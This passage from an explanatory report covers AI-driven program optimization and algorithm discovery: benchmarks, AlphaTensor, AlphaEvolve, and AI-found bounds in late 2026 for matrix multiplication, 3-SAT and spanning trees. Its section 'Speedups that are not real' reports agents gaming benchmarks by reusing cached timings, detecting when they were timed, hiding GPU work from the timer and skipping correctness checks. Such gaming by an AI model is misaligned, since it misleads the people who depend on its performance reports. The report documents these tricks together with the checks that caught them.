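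Most gains of this kind are constant-factor because they come from combining operations and moving less data, as in Mirage. But one KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, whose entries are zero except along the main diagonal, by an ordinary n-by-n matrix. The PyTorch version fills in all the zeros and does a full multiplication, which takes about 2n³ operations. A kernel that only scales each row of the second matrix takes n² operations, an asymptotic speedup that is possible only because the original program does so much unnecessary work. At n = 4,096, the kernel does about 8,000 times less arithmetic.

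*PerfCodeBench*, by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), is a set of 1,854 tasks about using hardware well. GPT-5 matched or beat the expert version on 61.6% of the tasks where a comparison was possible. Six strong models did much worse on GPU code than on ordinary code, writing correct C++ programs 75% of the time on average but correct GPU programs only 11% of the time.

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 12 programs that were slow by design. Typical flaws were poor cache use, missing vector instructions and loops that ran on only one core. The agents' average speedups ranged from 3.1 to 9.9 times. Fixing flaws like these gives constant-factor gains, so high scores on this benchmark are evidence of skill with hardware more than with algorithms. The agent framework also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 made a text-processing program 23 times faster with one framework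 and only 4% faster with another, though each result comes from a single run.

By October 2026, openly available models were outperforming automatic parallelizers by up to 5 times in *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026). Automatic parallelizers spread a program's loops across processor cores.

### Speedups that are not real

Agents sometimes raise their scores without making the program faster in general. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, found that up to 30% of a model's attempts at GSO tasks exploited the benchmark in ways the correctness tests missed. Many of these attempts still fell short of the benchmark's 95% threshold. A forum copy of the post gives a rate of 1–5% once that threshold is applied.

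Some agents in SWE-fficiency's early trials saved the result of one timing run and returned it in the next. Others inspected the running program to detect whether it was being timed. Ma and colleagues added checks that reject both tricks.

A program that returns stored answers can appear to have an asymptotic speedup. Retrieving an answer can take about the same time whatever the size of the problem, so the measured speedup grows with the input. Timing the program at several sizes would not detect this if the same inputs were reused. HPCAgent-Bench avoids the problem by generating new inputs from secret random seeds, and its automatic checks flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions as suspicious.

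GPU timing has its own weaknesses. In February 2025, Sakana AI reported that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. It then discovered that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid some of the correctness checks. In the CUDA-L1 project that year, a model in training learned to put work in extra queues on the GPU. The timer measured only the main queue, so it stopped before the work was done.

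It is not always obvious what counts as cheating, because a company that runs the same kind of query all day may want code that is fast only for that query. Cui and colleagues therefore judged suspicious cases individually and rejected speedups that depended on the details of the test.

The software engineer Dan Luu describes a milder version of the problem in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*. An agent spent a month speeding up a program for matching text patterns, using a public set of speed tests. On tests the agent had not seen, the program was more than ten times slower than the best existing programs. After Luu told the agent about the hidden tests, it brought the program up to the speed of good but second-tier competitors.

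### Newer models and longer runs

Most of the scores above understate what AI can do now. The newest models in the AlgoTune results are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stronger ones have since replaced both. Benchmarks also limit how much work a model can do. SWE-fficiency, for example, allowed one attempt per task, with at most three hours and 100 actions.

Limits on the number of actions may matter less than the models' tendency to stop early. When models fell short of the expert in SWE-fficiency, they had typically used 30 to 50 of their 100 allowed actions. Cui and colleagues had an agent write notes on its work, then started a new session from those notes. The second session improved the result in all eight trials, by 2% to 148%.

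Recent models are also very good at choosing known algorithms. Vals AI tested them on three years of problems from an international programming olympiad for school students. The inputs are usually large enough that a program whose running time grows too quickly will exceed the time limit. For 200,000 items, comparing every pair takes 20 billion steps, while sorting takes about 3.5 million. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 100%, including on the 2026 problems, which came out after their training. Modest scores on tuned libraries are therefore probably due more to how few asymptotic improvements remain in that code than to gaps in the models' knowledge.

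The kind of speedup still depends partly on the person who sets the task. Luu estimates that agents have cut the human time needed for a difficult optimization by a factor of 1,000 or more. In one experiment, Luu had an agent add a compiler to a tool that searches text files, which made representative searches about 7% faster. Luu points out that the obvious way to speed up repeated searches is to build an index. The work then depends mostly on how many files might match, whereas a search without an index has to scan all the text.

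These benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model can beat the best known algorithm, because they compare its code with existing code on inputs small enough to time. A matrix multiplication method with a record-low exponent would score worse than the ordinary method if it were faster only on matrices larger than those in the test. Finding such methods requires scoring candidates by their operation count or exponent, as researchers have done with systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

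## What did AI algorithm search find before the autumn of 2026?

Before the autumn of 2026, AI search systems mostly found ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. A few of these give algorithms that are asymptotically faster than Strassen's, but people had already proved much lower exponents for matrix multiplication by other methods. AI helped lower the best known exponent once, by about 0.00016. The improvements companies deployed appear to be constant-factor.

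### How a small scheme becomes an asymptotic algorithm

The schoolbook method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices, A and B, with eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Each entry of the result is a sum or difference of some of these. For example, the top right entry is p₃ + p₅, because the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

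Saving one multiplication is not worth the extra additions if the entries are single numbers. But the entries can also be blocks of a larger matrix, and then each of the seven products is itself a matrix multiplication that can use the same scheme. In general, if a scheme multiplies k-by-k matrices with m products, the running time is

T(n) = m·T(n/k) + c·n²,

where c·n² covers the additions. The matrices shrink to single numbers after log_k n rounds, which takes m^(log_k n) = n^(log_k m) multiplications. As long as m is greater than k², the total cost of the additions grows at the same rate, so the exponent is log_k m.

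| Scheme | Arithmetic | Schoolbook products | Products | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, 2-by-2 (1969) | Any | 8 | 7 | log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807 |
| Strassen applied twice, 4-by-4 | Any | 64 | 49 | log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807 |
| AlphaTensor, 4-by-4 (2022) | Modulo 2 | 64 | 47 | log₄ 47 ≈ 2.777 |
| AlphaEvolve, 4-by-4 (2025) | Complex numbers | 64 | 48 | log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792 |

For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the schoolbook method takes 68.7 billion multiplications, Strassen's takes 13.8 billion and the 48-product scheme takes 12.2 billion.

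When AlphaEvolve appeared, the best known exponent for matrix multiplication was 2.371339, and Dario Bini and colleagues had already reached 2.7799 in 1979. Neither AI scheme therefore improved asymptotically on the best known algorithm. However, the algorithms with record exponents are galactic, meaning they are faster only for matrices too large to occur in practice, while a 4-by-4 scheme is short enough to write down and run.

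### AlphaTensor

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog et al., 2022) turned the search for ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game, much as AlphaDev later did for machine code. The board is a tensor, a three-dimensional table of numbers. Each position corresponds to one entry of matrix A, one entry of matrix B and one entry of the result. The number there is 1 if the schoolbook method multiplies the first two entries and adds their product to the third, and 0 otherwise.

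In each move, the player chooses a combination of entries from A and a combination from B to multiply, and the entries of the result that use their product. The game then subtracts that product's contribution from the table. If the whole table reaches zero, the chosen products add up to the right answer, so the scheme is correct and uses one product per move. The player loses a point for each move, and loses more if it runs out of moves, depending on an estimate of how many products the remaining table would need.

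For most matrix sizes there are more than 10¹² possible moves per turn, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. AlphaTensor uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate how the game will end, and a tree search to look ahead. The network learns from its own games and from 5 million solved examples, which are easy to make because adding up random products gives a table with a known solution.

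After about a week of training, AlphaTensor found the 47-product scheme for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices. The scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the products needed to multiply a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one from 80 to 76, but for 4-by-4 matrices it found no scheme with fewer than 49 products. It found more than 14,000 different schemes with 49.

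Fawzi and colleagues also had AlphaTensor search for schemes that ran fast on a particular chip, by adding the measured running time to the score. These schemes were faster than Strassen's on large matrices but had the same exponent, so the speedup was a constant factor. Another constant-factor speedup came from a new method for multiplying a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal) by a list of n numbers, which halves the number of multiplications from about n² to about n²/2. AlphaTensor solved the cases from n = 3 to n = 6, and the researchers spotted the pattern and proved that it works for every n.

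### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, another Google DeepMind system, which uses a language model to improve one function in an otherwise fixed program. FunSearch prompts the model with two earlier versions of the function to get a better one, runs the result and stores it with its score. It keeps several separate populations of programs and regularly replaces the programs in the worst half of the populations with copies of good ones from the other half. A typical result took about a million attempts.

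FunSearch's best-known result is a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, larger than any such set known before. It also found rules for packing items into fewer bins. Both results improve the quality of solutions rather than the speed of programs.

AlphaEvolve works on whole files of code and needs only thousands of attempts. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its loop:

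1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database to improve, along with others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new version, starting with easy tests so that bad versions fail early.
5. The version and its scores go into the database, and the loop repeats.

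For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for schemes by gradually adjusting numbers to reduce an error, and improved that program instead of writing schemes itself. It scored each version by the lowest number of products the version reached and how often it reached that number from random starting points. After 15 rounds of changes, the program found the 48-product scheme.

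AlphaEvolve beat the previous record for 14 sizes of matrix. Most of these are rectangular, but three rotated copies of a rectangular scheme can be combined into a scheme for square matrices. When the schemes are compared this way, only three of the 14 have a lower exponent than Strassen's. One of the three multiplies a 3-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-6 matrix (an exponent of 2.798), and another multiplies a 3-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-7 matrix (2.805).

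### What the scorer has to supply

All these systems depend on a scoring program that works without human judgment. It has to reject wrong answers, run fast enough to score thousands of attempts or more, and give partial improvements a better score. Google Cloud, which opened AlphaEvolve to its customers in July 2026, tells them to score correctness, performance and operational constraints.

Matrix multiplication is unusually well suited to AI algorithm search. A 4-by-4 scheme is correct if it reproduces a table of 4,096 numbers, which a computer can check exactly. The scheme has to work even when ab and ba differ, because recursion applies it to blocks of a larger matrix, and the order in which blocks are multiplied matters. Novikov and colleagues point out that some 4-by-4 methods with fewer than 49 multiplications cannot be applied recursively. For a correct scheme, the number of multiplications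 determines how fast the operation count grows with matrix size.

Few other problems have a small object that determines the growth rate in this way. A search scored by running time mostly favors constant-factor speedups at the tested sizes. A better bound usually requires a proof, which these systems were not designed to write. This probably explains why they left most classic records unchanged. On August 10, 2026, for instance, *Find a deterministic linear-time comparison-based MST algorithm* still listed Bernard Chazelle's bound from 2000 as the record for minimum spanning trees.

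### Follow-ups by people and conventional programs

Conventional search caught up with AlphaTensor almost at once. In *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) describe their "quick response". They had found more 47-product schemes and reduced the number of products for 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 to 95, one fewer than AlphaTensor needed.

Their method, which uses no neural network, starts from a correct scheme, looks for two products that share a factor, and rewrites them without changing the final result. After many random rewrites, two products sometimes become similar enough to merge into one.

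Moosbauer and Michael Poole later multiplied 5-by-5 matrices with 93 products, which AlphaEvolve matched but did not beat, and 6-by-6 matrices with 153. The 6-by-6 scheme has an exponent of 2.8075, slightly worse than Strassen's 2.8074. *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms* (2025) uses both schemes as starting points to find better ones for rectangular matrices.

People also improved AlphaEvolve's 48-product scheme, which originally needed complex numbers. These are slower to multiply than real numbers. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a version that works without them, in any arithmetic that allows division by 2.

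That version needed 315 additions and other simple operations for each 4-by-4 product. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 204 with conventional optimization software. Applied recursively to n-by-n matrices, the new scheme takes about 7.375·n^2.7925 operations, compared with 6·n^2.8074 for the usual version of Strassen's algorithm. It therefore uses fewer operations only when n exceeds about 1.06 million, and a single matrix of that size would fill 9 terabytes.

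Both algorithms have variants that first convert the matrices to a more convenient form, which lowers the constants to 5.667 and 5. The crossover is then only about n = 4,500, ignoring the conversion itself. Even past that point, the new scheme's advantage is slight, because it grows by only 2% each time n quadruples. These figures also count operations, not time, and assume that the recursion continues down to single numbers, whereas practical programs switch to the ordinary method much earlier.

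### AlphaEvolve's savings in use

Google has saved more from AlphaEvolve's constant-factor improvements than it is likely to save from the new schemes. Novikov and colleagues report these:

| Where | What changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini | How it divides matrices into blocks | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% |
| Data centers | The rule for assigning jobs to machines | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |
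| An attention kernel | Compiler-generated code for GPUs | 32% faster |
| Code before and after that kernel | Preparation of inputs and outputs | 15% faster |

The training kernel does the same arithmetic as before, so its speedup did not come from the 48-product scheme. AlphaEvolve used half of a collection of real matrix shapes to write a rule for choosing block sizes, and the researchers tested the rule on the other half. If making the kernel 23% faster saved 1% of training time, the kernel probably accounted for only about 5% of that time, which is the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

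The scheduling rule is a formula a few lines long that compares a job's processor and memory needs with what each machine has free. It reduces the number of machines that run out of one resource while the other sits idle. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) noted that the rule had been in use for over a year.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed more improvements. Google's Spanner database was writing 20% less extra data to storage. With AlphaEvolve, the payments company Klarna had doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, had sped up training and use of its molecular models about fourfold. Each improvement is reported as a single figure, with no measurements at different input sizes, but nothing in the descriptions suggests a change in growth rate.

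### TTT-Discover

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, January 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which trains its language model during the search on the one problem it is trying to solve, whereas AlphaEvolve's model stays the same throughout a search. In each of 50 rounds, an open model makes 512 attempts, mostly starting from promising earlier solutions. For a kernel, the reward is 1 divided by the running time, or zero if the output is wrong. The training gives extra weight to the best attempts instead of improving the average, because only the best one matters. A run costs about $500.

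The researchers tested the model with extra training on a past competition to write a kernel for part of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the model's kernel took 2,198 microseconds, about half the time of the best human entry. On the newer H100, it took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry and 5,390 for the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without the extra training. In a second kernel competition, the model did not significantly beat the best human entry.

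The competition's organizers reviewed the winning kernel and found that it combined small operations to reduce memory traffic and used lower-precision numbers. It used Nvidia's standard library for the matrix multiplication, the part that takes about n³ steps, so the speedup is constant-factor.

Changing the model's weights may not be necessary. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), a fixed model that kept notes on earlier attempts scored higher than test-time training on all five mathematical tasks. In one direct comparison, it used over 80% less computation.

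### The best known exponent

In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. This is the clearest case before that autumn of AI improving on a best known growth rate.

Earlier researchers had already shown that any valid solution to a certain optimization problem proves an upper bound on the exponent, so the bound could serve as the score. Dupont and colleagues rewrote the problem to run on graphics processors, which let them adjust about 7 million numbers instead of 25,000. This accounted for about 60% of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then achieved the rest by modifying their optimization program. A separate program checked the final bound in exact arithmetic.

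The gain is about as large as most of those since 1990, but it is far too small to matter in practice. If the constant factors were equal, the new algorithm would be only 0.2% faster for matrices with a million rows, and it would not be twice as fast until they had about 10¹⁸⁵⁸ rows. Dupont and colleagues thought larger improvements would probably need new mathematical ideas. In the autumn of 2026, AI lowered the exponent to 9/4.

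## Which asymptotically faster algorithms did AI find in the autumn of 2026?

Between October 6 and November 24, 2026, AI systems found asymptotically faster algorithms than any previously published for at least ten well-known problems, including matrix multiplication, the Fourier transform and satisfiability. For matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, AI also proved that no algorithm can have a significantly lower growth rate. It is debatable whether this counts as program optimization, because the systems worked on open mathematical problems and wrote proofs instead of faster code.

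### The new bounds

The largest batch came from OpenAI on October 6. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveys this release, which contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 families of problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the ones on theoretical computer science. The table gives the main algorithmic results of the autumn, leaving out constant factors:

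| Published | Problem | Best earlier growth rate | New growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Multiplying two n-by-n matrices | n^2.371177 (August 2026) | n^2.25 |
| October 6 | Multiplying two n-digit integers | n log n (2019) | Below n log n |
| October 6 | Fourier transform of n numbers | n log n (1965) | Slightly below n log n |
| October 6 | Subset Sum for n numbers | 2^(0.5n) (1974) | 2^(0.49n) |
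| October 6 | Matching in a network of n points and m links | m·√n (1980) | Almost linear |
| October 6 | Approximate edit distance | n^(1+ε), less accurate for smaller ε (2020) | Almost linear |
| October 26–27 | 3-SAT with n variables | About 1.307ⁿ | 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)) |
| November 23 | Minimum spanning tree, without randomness | m·α(m,n) (2000) | m |
| November 24 | Fourier transform of n numbers | Slightly below n log n | n·(log n)^(1/2+o(1)) |

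The term o(1) shrinks toward zero as n grows, and "almost linear" means n^(1+o(1)) or m^(1+o(1)). Matching means pairing up as many linked points as possible. "Exact matching" in OpenAI's title most likely means finding the largest set of pairs rather than an approximation to it.

Some of these gains are small even if the new algorithm's constant factor is no worse. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The 1974 method splits the numbers into two halves, lists all 2^(n/2) sums of each half, and searches for two sums, one from each list, that add up to the target. Lowering the exponent from 0.5n to 0.49n only halves the work at n = 100, although the speedup doubles with every additional 100 numbers.

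OpenAI's first improvement to the Fourier transform was smaller still. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, gives the running time as n·(log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". If the constant factors were equal, this would save less than one part in a trillion of the running time on a million numbers.

The public record may also be incomplete. Aaronson was "virtually certain" that the AI companies were holding back at least one major result on breaking encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses they had found. Those weaknesses may or may not involve asymptotically faster algorithms.

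### Human involvement and checking

People contributed little to the central ideas but more to checking and explaining them:

| Result | System | Human role | Form of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, 9/4 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Mathematicians later wrote their own proofs | Lean and human proofs |
| 3-SAT, OpenAI | Internal OpenAI model | A researcher published a simpler version | Lean, for a weaker but still subexponential bound |
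| 3-SAT, Anthropic | Internal Claude research model | None in finding the core algorithm | Lean |
| Minimum spanning tree | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | The authors simplified and clarified the work | Verification by the authors |
| Matrix multiplication, lower bound | OpenAI model | None reported | Lean |

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Xie recorded Lean versions of the main theorem for 19 of 38 prominent families in the October 6 release, including matrix multiplication. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, but these were unformalized papers on algebraic geometry, not algorithms.

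According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372, or about 9%.

Anthropic and OpenAI reached their satisfiability results at almost the same time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core algorithm to October 16 and says that Claude found it with no human input, using 14 million output tokens (short pieces of text). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) dates OpenAI's manuscript to October 17, with a revision on October 25.

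### How polynomials lowered the matrix multiplication exponent

OpenAI's model lowered the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent twice. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) lists a manuscript from September 24 with a bound just below 2.258 and one from October 2 with a bound of 9/4. The second bound is about 0.121 below the August record, a drop roughly 750 times as large as the improvement AlphaEvolve helped make in August. If the constant factors were equal, the new algorithm would be about five times faster than the August one for matrices with a million rows.

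The new approach uses polynomials, such as 2 + 3*z* + *z*², because computing their product takes few multiplications. If one polynomial has *a* coefficients and the other has *b*, the schoolbook method takes *ab* multiplications, but *a* + *b* − 1 are enough. The product has *a* + *b* − 1 coefficients, so its values at that many points determine it, and each value takes one multiplication, of the two polynomials' values at that point.

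OpenAI's proof did not include an algorithm. It used Strassen's theory of the "asymptotic spectrum", which compares multiplication problems by numerical measures. Bounding all these measures proves that algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but does not show how to build them.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned the idea into an explicit algorithm. Suppose we need to multiply one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, …, P_{c+1}. Pass's method does this with c multiplications instead of c + 1, then fits in part of another product:

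1. Combine neighboring polynomials into E_j = P_j − z·P_{j+1}, for j from 1 to c, and compute the c products A·E_j.
2. Multiply the jth product by z^(j−1) and add them all up. Multiplying by a power of z only shifts the coefficients. The terms in the middle cancel, leaving A·P₁ − z^c·A·P_{c+1}.
3. If c is large enough, the two remaining terms do not overlap, so the first coefficients give A·P₁. Subtracting A·E₁ from it gives z·A·P₂, and repeating this step gives the other products.
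4. Use the gap between the two remaining terms. Add one coefficient of another polynomial, Q, to each E_j, multiplied by a symbol ε. Part of A·Q then appears in the gap, multiplied by ε. Dividing by ε recovers that part, and setting ε to zero removes Q from the other results.

The first three steps save nothing overall, because every E_j has one more coefficient than the original polynomials, but the fourth makes the method worthwhile. In one of Pass's examples, the number of results per multiplication rises by a factor of 1 + 2/c, while the polynomials become longer by a factor of 1 + 3/c.

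Pass then applies the same trick to polynomials in many variables, which multiplies the gains together. Further steps allow a different A for each product and shrink all three dimensions of a matrix multiplication (the rows of the first matrix, the columns of the second and the dimension they share). The result is an identity like Strassen's for block matrices of some fixed size. Applying it recursively gives any exponent above

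(3/2)·log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

| c | Exponent approached |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.691 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

Even c = 10 beats the August record. As c grows, the two logarithms approach 3/c and 2/c, so the exponent approaches (3/2)·(3/2) = 9/4. Pass calls the algorithm galactic.

On October 22, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended OpenAI's proof from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The paper also showed that recombining the same ingredients cannot give a result below 9/4.

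Their version does even better on some rectangular matrices. It multiplies an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix in O(n⁴⁺ᵋ) operations for any ε > 0. The exponent cannot be lower than 4 because the product has n⁴ entries.

*Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) appeared on October 27, three days before Pass's paper. In November, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave a more direct proof using a variant of a concept that Coppersmith and Winograd introduced in 1990.

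### Satisfiability in less than exponential time

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause has at most three conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) cites a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps for n variables. Later algorithms reduced the 1.618 to about 1.307, but still took exponential time.

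In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that for some ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps. In Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the running time of the new algorithms is

2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)).

Dividing the exponent by n leaves a multiple of log log n/√log n, which approaches zero as n grows. For every ε > 0, the exponent is therefore eventually less than εn, so the hypothesis is false. But log log n/√log n shrinks very slowly, and with base-2 logarithms it is still about 0.66 at n = 2¹⁰⁰.

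Both algorithms count all the assignments that satisfy a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Majdoddin (2026) explains how Anthropic's algorithm does this in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The algorithm converts the formula into a network of K nodes in which every pair is connected. Each connection carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that assigns a number to every combination of strings on its connections. The goal is to multiply the nodes' numbers together for each possible setting of the strings and add up the results. If each table contains a 1 where the node's share of the clauses is satisfied and a 0 elsewhere, the total is the number of satisfying assignments.

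Trying every setting of S bits takes 2^S steps. The algorithm instead replaces the requirement that two nodes agree on the string between them with a sum of positive and negative terms. Each term takes less computation, and the unwanted parts cancel exactly. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network.

Each extra level of this recursion squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle and divides the exponent per bit by √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit falls in proportion to 1/√log K, which produces the √log n in the running time. The log log n comes from a preliminary step that breaks a formula with many clauses into formulas with fewer clauses.

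OpenAI found a different algorithm. Cook notes that Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of the proof on October 26, the day of OpenAI's announcement. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published what they called an "elementary refutation" in November.

The result also gives subexponential algorithms for other problems that translate efficiently into 3-SAT. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples such as Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the fewest points in a network that touch every link. If the chosen points must also form a connected network, the natural translation needs about n log n variables, so the new running time is no longer subexponential in n.

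Lower bounds that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis may need only slight changes. Brunner and colleagues base them instead on a 1990 conjecture by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt, which allows algorithms like the new ones. The conjecture implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any c below 1, such as 0.99. The old hypothesis ruled out any algorithm for finding a round trip that visits every point of a planar network once if the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than √n. The 1990 conjecture still rules out exponents such as n^0.49.

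A version of SETH for formulas with clauses of any length also remains open. The proof that edit distance takes about n² steps can assume that version instead, so the quadratic lower bound may still hold despite the refutation.

### Minimum spanning trees and matching lower bounds

On November 23, Khanna, Putterman and Song published their linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that the AI supplied the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

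Researchers had known a randomized algorithm with linear expected time since 1995. Chazelle's deterministic bound has an extra factor of α, which is so small in practice that removing it would make the algorithm at most about four times faster if the constant factors were equal. Removing α was a famous open problem, but solving it has little practical value unless the new algorithm also has small constants.

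The next day OpenAI proved that the matrix multiplication exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. Previous lower bounds on the number of multiplications were only constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², so they did not rule out an exponent of 2.

According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the theorem also implies that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 4,096 that is about 67 million, compared with 68.7 billion for the schoolbook method, so no algorithm covered by the theorem can reduce the number by more than a factor of 1,024 at that size.

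The proof assumes that some algorithm has an exponent below 9/4 and derives a contradiction. Such an algorithm could repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a separate lower bound allows. The Lean version covers algorithms that use addition, subtraction and multiplication.

OpenAI also proved new upper and lower bounds on the number of arithmetic steps needed for the Fourier transform of n numbers, where each step adds multiples of two numbers. Both bounds are n·(log n)^(1/2+o(1)), so they match up to the o(1) in the exponent. Ignoring constant factors and the o(1), transforming a million numbers would take about 4.5 times fewer steps than with the fast Fourier transform.

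### How many of the October results are faster algorithms

Only a minority of the computer science results in the October 6 release are clearly faster algorithms. Fortnow lists 40 families, containing 73 papers, under theoretical computer science. This count puts each family in one group, based on its title:

- A family counts as a faster algorithm if the title gives a running time or operation count that improves on the best earlier one.
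- It counts as hardness or a lower bound if the title announces a limit on algorithms, circuits, automata or a standard solution method, or a theorem whose main use is to prove such limits.
- Everything else counts as neither.

| Group | Families | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Faster algorithm | 8 | Matrix multiplication, Subset Sum, scheduling on three identical machines |
| Hardness or lower bound | 12 | The Unique Games Conjecture, coloring three-colorable graphs |
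| Neither | 20 | Better approximations, memory savings, mathematical conjectures |

The first group consists of the six October 6 problems in the earlier table, the scheduling problem, and a family of two-player games that includes mean-payoff games. The new algorithms for these games run in quasipolynomial time, meaning the exponent of n grows only as a power of log n.

The count of eight is probably too low, because seven families in the "neither" group concern a computational task but have titles that give no running time. Three of these are about approximate counting, and one is about factoring polynomials without randomness. If all seven contain faster algorithms, the total is 15. The other 13 families in the group include two that save memory, such as the proof that L = BPL, and four that improve the quality of answers instead of the speed.

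Even eight in one release is a lot compared with the roughly two improvements a year that Sherry and Thompson found across 113 textbook algorithm families. The comparison is loose, because many of the October problems are not in textbooks and OpenAI published only the attempts that succeeded. The count also leaves out the results on 3-SAT and minimum spanning trees, which came later.

### Is this program optimization?

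The systems received a mathematical problem and returned a proof, whereas ordinary program optimization starts with a working program and produces a faster one. The original proof of the 9/4 bound did not specify an algorithm, so nobody could have compiled it into a program. Explicit algorithms came later from people such as Pass and Shpilka. Majdoddin notes that both companies said their satisfiability algorithms were not meant to be run.

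Earlier automated tools did not always start from a program or produce one. KIDS started from a formal statement of the problem, and AlphaTensor produced lists of products for multiplying matrices. A new algorithm can also make programs faster later, when a programmer or a language model implements it. The satisfiability proofs already provide most of what an implementer would need, since they are constructive and give concrete algorithms, as *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) points out.

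Majdoddin used Claude models to optimize one of these algorithms, reducing the crossover size of Anthropic's method by choosing better group sizes and a more efficient starting case for the recursion. This is much like tuning a program, except that the method would be faster only on inputs too large for anyone to run.

The results clearly count as automated discovery of asymptotic speedups over the best known algorithms, although for matrix multiplication OpenAI's model proved that faster algorithms existed and people then constructed them. The results do not yet count as practical program optimization, which requires an implementation that runs faster than existing programs on inputs people have.

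## At what input sizes do the new algorithms pay off?

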